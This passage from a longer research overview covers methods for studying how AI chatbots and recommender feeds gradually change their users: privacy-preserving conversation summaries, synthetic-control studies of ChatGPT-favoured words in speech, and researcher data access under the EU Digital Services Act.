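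Google researchers have built private alternatives to Clio. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that groups chatbot conversations into clusters, adding noise when it forms the clusters and when it counts the conversations in each. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary sees only the most common keywords, so it can't repeat details from anyone's conversation.

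*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) found that under a strict privacy limit (ε = 0.1), Urania could no longer produce a reasonable number of clusters or describe them well. The paper's own system, also called Calliope, skips the numerical clustering. It counts keywords across all the documents, adds noise to the counts, drops the rare keywords, and has a language model propose topics from the rest. Under a strict limit, its topics get broader but still make sense. If no keywords survive, however, the model proposes topics from general knowledge, so a plausible list of topics may contain no information about the users.

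Cohen and colleagues tested Calliope on public texts such as banking queries and film reviews, not on chat logs. Their guarantee protects a single document, as Urania's protects a single conversation. A study of drift would need to protect a person's whole history, which they leave to future work.

### Words favoured by ChatGPT in unscripted speech

Recordings of public speech raise fewer privacy problems than chat logs and can show changes that continue after people close the app. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve", more often than people did before its release in late 2022. If people now say these words more often in conversation, they may have picked up the habit from ChatGPT.

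Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, looked for such changes in podcasts and in academic talks on YouTube. They compared the monthly frequency of "delve" with a synthetic control, which is an estimate of how often speakers would have used the word without ChatGPT. To make one, a researcher takes several comparison series that ChatGPT should not have affected, such as the frequencies of other words. The researcher then finds the weights wⱼ that make their average follow the target word as closely as possible before the release:

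minimize Σₜ [Y(t) − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ(t)]², over the months t before the release

Y(t) is the frequency of the target word and Xⱼ(t) is that of comparison word j. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. The estimated effect is the gap, after the release, between the target word's frequency and the weighted average of the comparison words' frequencies. The table gives invented frequencies per million words.

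| | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Comparison word A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Comparison word B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| **Synthetic control (half A, half B)** | **4.0** | **4.4** | **5.0** |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole rise of 3.6 since 2021 to ChatGPT. The synthetic control suggests that 0.6 of it would have happened anyway, which leaves an effect of 3.0. A real study needs data from many more months before the release, because a synthetic control can easily match two points by chance.

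In the academic talks, "delve" rose after ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues also fitted trend lines that could change slope at the release date, and found significant increases for other words that ChatGPT uses especially often, including "comprehend", "boast" and "swift". Talks are weaker evidence than podcasts because podcast speech is more spontaneous, while a lecturer may be reading a script that ChatGPT helped to write. The researchers therefore treat the talks as a check on their podcast results.

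*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also uses podcasts and reports traces of AI-associated language in unscripted English. It compares episodes mostly from 2019 to 2021 with episodes from 2023 to 2025. The researchers listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that people were speaking freely. The study tracks 34 rather formal words, which are less likely to come up in casual talk.

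Earlier research had picked out those 34 words because their use had already grown considerably since ChatGPT's release. If something else caused that growth, such as a change in the subjects people discuss, it would probably have made the words more common in speech too. "Delve" has also become well known as a sign of AI writing, so some speakers may be joking about the word rather than adopting it. A synthetic control can't remove influences like these, which affect the 34 words but not the comparison words.

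The speakers may also have changed. If podcasts in 2024 had more guests from universities than in 2020, formal words would become more common even if nobody spoke differently, just as new users raised the average in the invented logs. Researchers could correct for this more easily with podcasts than with conversation logs, because many hosts have published hours of speech every month for years. They could compare each host with their own earlier episodes without asking a company for data.

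### When the influence reaches people who don't use AI

Even if the same hosts said "delve" more often over time, that wouldn't show that they use ChatGPT. They could have picked up the word from guests, colleagues or articles. Because non-users can pick up words this way, they make a poor control group.

Suppose 40% of hosts use ChatGPT and nobody's speech would have changed without it. Users now say the favoured words 5 more times per million words, and non-users say them 3 more times because they hear them from others. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 2 per million. But the average increase across all hosts is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 per million, so the comparison misses almost half of ChatGPT's influence.

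A synthetic control can go wrong in a similar way. If people now say "delve" instead of comparison word A, ChatGPT has lowered A's frequency. Suppose A reached 4.0 in 2024 but would have reached 5.0 without ChatGPT. The synthetic control should then have been 5.5, and the true effect on "delve" is 2.5 rather than 3.0. Comparison words with unrelated meanings avoid this problem, but they may follow the target word less closely before the release.

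Randomizing whole groups, as Felton recommends for studies of social media, could measure some of the spillover. A large employer might randomly choose some offices where half the staff get an AI assistant and others where nobody does. Comparing people without access in the two kinds of office would show how much they pick up from colleagues who have it. The same design would work for beliefs and other habits.

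A comparison between offices would still miss any influence that reaches all of them, for example through podcasts and news articles, because that influence cancels out. To estimate it, researchers have to use recordings from before ChatGPT's release to work out how speech would have changed without ChatGPT.

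## Legal access to platform data for independent researchers

AI companies can follow millions of users for years because they hold the records. Independent researchers have mostly had to build their own assistant, pay people to change a setting or accept a company's invitation. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, has also let approved researchers demand internal data from the largest platforms. The procedure is slow and covers only certain risks, and by May 2026 nobody had obtained any data through it.

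### What an independent study needs to know

Independent researchers who see only clicks can't tell whether a person's tastes changed or the platform showed them different items, so they also need data on what each person was shown. To compare versions of the system, they need to know which one each person had. They also need to know when the company changed the ranking, because an overnight update can look like a gradual change in the person.

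The last problem arose after Meta's 2020 election experiments, when other academics had to use a separate dataset to estimate the effect of unreported emergency changes to Facebook's ranking.

An independent study of drift needs at least the following records.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What the system showed each person, with times and positions | A changed menu looks like a changed taste |
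| What each person clicked, watched, skipped or wrote | Researchers can't see how people responded |
| The version each person had, and how the company chose who got it | Differences between people look like effects of the version |
| A dated list of changes to the system | An update looks like drift |
| The dates on which each person joined and left | Survivorship bias |
| A code that stays the same for each person over time | An influx of new users looks like change in existing ones |
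| Survey answers on beliefs or mood, linked with consent | Researchers can measure only behaviour |

For an assistant, the first row means its replies. The version includes the model, the company's standing instructions to it, and whether it could remember earlier conversations.

Researchers can collect survey answers on their own, but they need the company for most of the other data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out how the DSA's access right works in practice. Its examples of data that researchers can request include individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalize recommendations, results of A/B tests, and changelogs for moderation systems. These examples are in the recitals, the explanatory part of an EU law, so they help applicants argue for access but don't guarantee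 it.

### Who can apply, and for what

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". They can ask a company directly for data that are already public, such as posts, or they can apply to a public authority for "vetted researcher" status to get internal data. Researchers can get a record of what each person saw only through the second route.

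Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires vetted researchers to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The data and the period they request must be necessary and proportionate. The status covers a single project, so a team has to apply again for its next study.

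The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures companies take against them. The official text from the Council of the European Union lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors or people's mental and physical well-being, among others, but it doesn't list drift. A team could reasonably ask whether a feed slowly makes teenagers more anxious, but would struggle to justify asking whether it narrows adults' taste in music. Applicants don't have to prove harm in advance, because foreseeable effects also count, but they have to name a harm before they have measured any change.

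Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that assesses researchers' applications for data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025) describes the coordinator as an intermediary between researchers and companies. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For most of the largest platforms, this is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but that coordinator only gives an opinion.

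### A request for two years of viewing records

Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a video app based in Ireland gradually leads young adults to like extreme dieting videos. The team connects this change to mental well-being and wants two years of records.

A request for every user's records would almost certainly be disproportionate. The team could instead request records for 20,000 randomly chosen people aged 18 to 24 who opened accounts in the same month, including those who later left. Topic labels would be enough, without the videos. Taking one week of records from each month would cut the volume by more than three-quarters and still show a slow trend. To justify requesting two years of records, the team could cite the Pandora experiment, where the effect of extra ads took 12 to 15 months to level off.

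The table shows how long the process could take if the platform objects at every stage and everyone meets the deadlines.

| Step | Time limit | Weeks since application |
|---|---|---|
| The Irish coordinator approves the application and sends the platform a "reasoned request" | 80 working days | 16 |
| The platform asks for changes to the request | 15 days | 18 |
| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days | 20 |
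| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| The coordinator and the platform appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 |

The coordinator can refuse mediation, which would save about three months. It can also spend more than 80 working days on a difficult application, and either side can go to court.

The platform can ask for changes only by arguing that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case it has to propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, although they may justify stricter security.

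This request could easily fail because the data no longer exists. The delegated act doesn't require companies to keep exposure logs in case a researcher asks for them, so a platform that deletes its logs after 90 days can truthfully reply that it has nothing older. A team planning a two-year study may do better to apply early and ask for the records as they accumulate.

The coordinator also decides whether the team can download the data or must use a secure processing environment, a closed system where researchers can analyse records but not take them away. The company or a third party may run this environment, and the operator must log who uses it and provide enough computing power. The recitals mention the possibility of combining platform data with other sources, so the team could add survey answers from users who consent.

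Suppose the team gets its records and finds that dieting videos grew from 2% to 6% of the videos the app showed these people, while the share of dieting videos they watched to the end stayed at 30%. Their viewing of dieting videos tripled, but there is no sign that they developed a stronger taste for them. If the share watched to the end had risen to 45%, their tastes might have changed, or the app might have become better at choosing dieting videos each person liked. Even a real change in taste could have come from a dieting trend outside the app.

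### Applications, refusals and fines

The Commission opened its application portal on 28 October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the request they and a colleague submitted that day for TikTok data on paid political content. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted the request. The Irish coordinator rejected it in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The applicants worked full-time at two Dutch universities but failed to prove it because their documents were not in a language the Irish authority accepts. They also had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they requested.

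Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that applying for data access is a legal procedure and that researchers need their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They still think strict safeguards are right for data this sensitive. Their team applied before much of the official guidance existed, so later applicants may do better.

Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) cites a Commission official as saying that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none had yet obtained access. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting on 19 May at which the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. Coordinators must publish a summary of every request they send to a platform,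 so anyone can check the portal for approvals.

Enforcement has concentrated on public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data. Two months earlier, the Commission had issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok also made such access too difficult. Meta has since made binding commitments, but *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published by the Commission on 30 November 2026, describes tools for reporting content and making complaints and does not mention researchers.

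The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so companies have a strong reason to comply. But even perfect access to public data would do little for the study of drift, because public posts don't show what appeared in any one person's feed.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million ChatGPT users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

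OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT data. If the coordinator took the full 80 working days, a team that applied in the first week of January could expect a decision in late April at the earliest.

OpenAI could argue that the label "search engine" limits its duties to conversations in which people use ChatGPT to search, such as asking for today's train times. That would exclude conversations about a break-up, for example, which matter more for studying loneliness or dependence. This argument has not been tested in a data request. An assistant inside a designated platform, such as Grok on X, may be covered as part of that platform. Separate assistants such as Claude have no such duties unless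 the Commission designates them too.

### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a similar right through regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers. Researchers have no right to data under the Act until ministers make those regulations. In July 2025 Ofcom, the regulator, set out three options: clarifying what data companies may already share, creating new duties to share it, or setting up an independent intermediary.

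Ofcom has stronger powers for its own investigations. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require a company to carry out a specified test or demonstration while Ofcom watches remotely. Such a test could show how a recommender responds to a particular kind of account, but the power is not designed for experiments that assign real users to different feeds for a year.

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first introduced in 2021, would have required platforms to share data with approved researchers, but Congress has not passed it. Such laws could also face First Amendment challenges, because courts may treat forced disclosure as compelled speech. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join X's effort to overturn the European fine.

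American researchers may still benefit from the European law. The delegated act provides for transfers of personal data outside the EU, although the research has to concern risks within the EU.

### Collaboration, donated data and independent tools

The Meta election project is the best-documented example of collaboration with a company. Meta paid none of the outside academics, and they had the final say over what the papers concluded, but only Meta's staff could work with the raw data. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he advised against using the project as a model, because Meta had influenced what the academics could study and they often didn't know enough about its systems to ask for what they were missing.

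Wagner's criticism fits the later dispute over the emergency changes. Good faith on both sides is not enough if outsiders lack a complete record of what the company changed. An academic with vetted access could ask for that record, but only if they knew it existed. The data catalogues that companies must publish should help, but the delegated act doesn't require them to be exhaustive.

Users can also request their own data and give it to researchers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) used such copies from 347 people, with records of 9.2 million recommended videos. Average daily use rose with time since joining TikTok, which looks like a growing habit. But people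 who had lost interest and left were unlikely to donate their data, so survivorship bias could explain some of the rise.

Users can donate their data files to researchers without the company's permission, and the files can cover years before the study began. However, they rarely show which ranking or model version a person had.

Independent tools, such as browser extensions, are the most flexible option but also the easiest for a company to obstruct. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, while the researchers said they collected data only from consenting volunteers.

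| Route | What researchers can see | Who can stop the study | Can researchers randomize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Internal records that the coordinator approves | The coordinator or a court | No |
| Collaboration | What the company agrees to share | The company | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Data donation | Whatever is in each user's file | Each user, for their own data | Only by asking participants to behave differently |
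| Browser extension | What appears in one browser | The company, by blocking the tool or accounts | Yes, by changing what participants see |

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is the strongest reason for companies to be cautious about sharing data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a researcher's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Two years of viewing or chat records reveal far more than a profile page, and removing names doesn't make them anonymous. Researchers reply that companies already use these records to run their business, and that letting researchers analyze them in a secure environment is safer than sending files to universities. Even then, each additional person with access adds some risk of a leak.

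Companies have weaker security and trade-secret grounds for refusing data to a study of drift than to some other research. A competitor could profit from the formula behind a ranking, and a spammer could use it to evade moderation, but the team in the dieting example needs only a version label, the date of each change and a short description of what changed. If even the description is too sensitive, the company can propose an alternative.

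Engineers also have to spend time on each request, finding the right records, explaining them and supporting the researchers who use them. Companies that run thousands of experiments a year can manage fifty requests but might not manage thousands, so coordinators have good reason to reject vague requests, and researchers have good reason to share a common set of records.

### Records without the power to randomize

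Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data, but neither it nor the delegated act lets them order a company to show different feeds to randomly chosen users. A vetted team could have perfect records of what 20,000 people saw over two years and still have no comparison group to show how those people would have changed without the app.

Existing records contain some randomization, because companies run many A/B tests. If researchers could find out which group each person had been in, they could compare the groups a year after a test ended, when everyone was using the same version. Google used this approach to measure ads blindness. The delegated act mentions the results of A/B tests but not individual assignments, so applicants would have to argue for access to the assignments. They could also study only the changes the company had chosen to test, most of which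 it tested for only a few weeks.

Researchers can also compare countries where a feature launches at different times. Suppose a platform introduces autoplay in Spain in March and in Portugal in September. Between February and August, late-night viewing rises from 10% to 14% of total viewing in Spain and from 9% to 11% in Portugal. If the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of autoplay is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. A dated changelog makes this comparison possible. However, companies don't choose at random where to launch first, and a national holiday or election could account for the 2-point difference.

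Regulators are in a better position than independent researchers to ask for experiments. The DSA lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures companies may take to reduce risks, and companies can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments. Those commitments could in principle include a year-long holdout with independent surveys, although Meta's commitments of November 2026 deal with other matters.

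The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and researchers can also use this setting to run randomized experiments. A team could recruit volunteers, pay a random half of them to use that version for a year, and survey everyone regularly. Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment with X's feed setting for seven weeks. Vetted access would add records of what participants were shown, which their own reports can't supply. The team could recruit people who were just opening an account, to avoid studying only people whom the personalized feed had already influenced.

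A team could similarly randomize which participants turn on ChatGPT's memory. The team couldn't randomize how much the model flatters participants, because only OpenAI can randomly assign ChatGPT users to different versions of the model.
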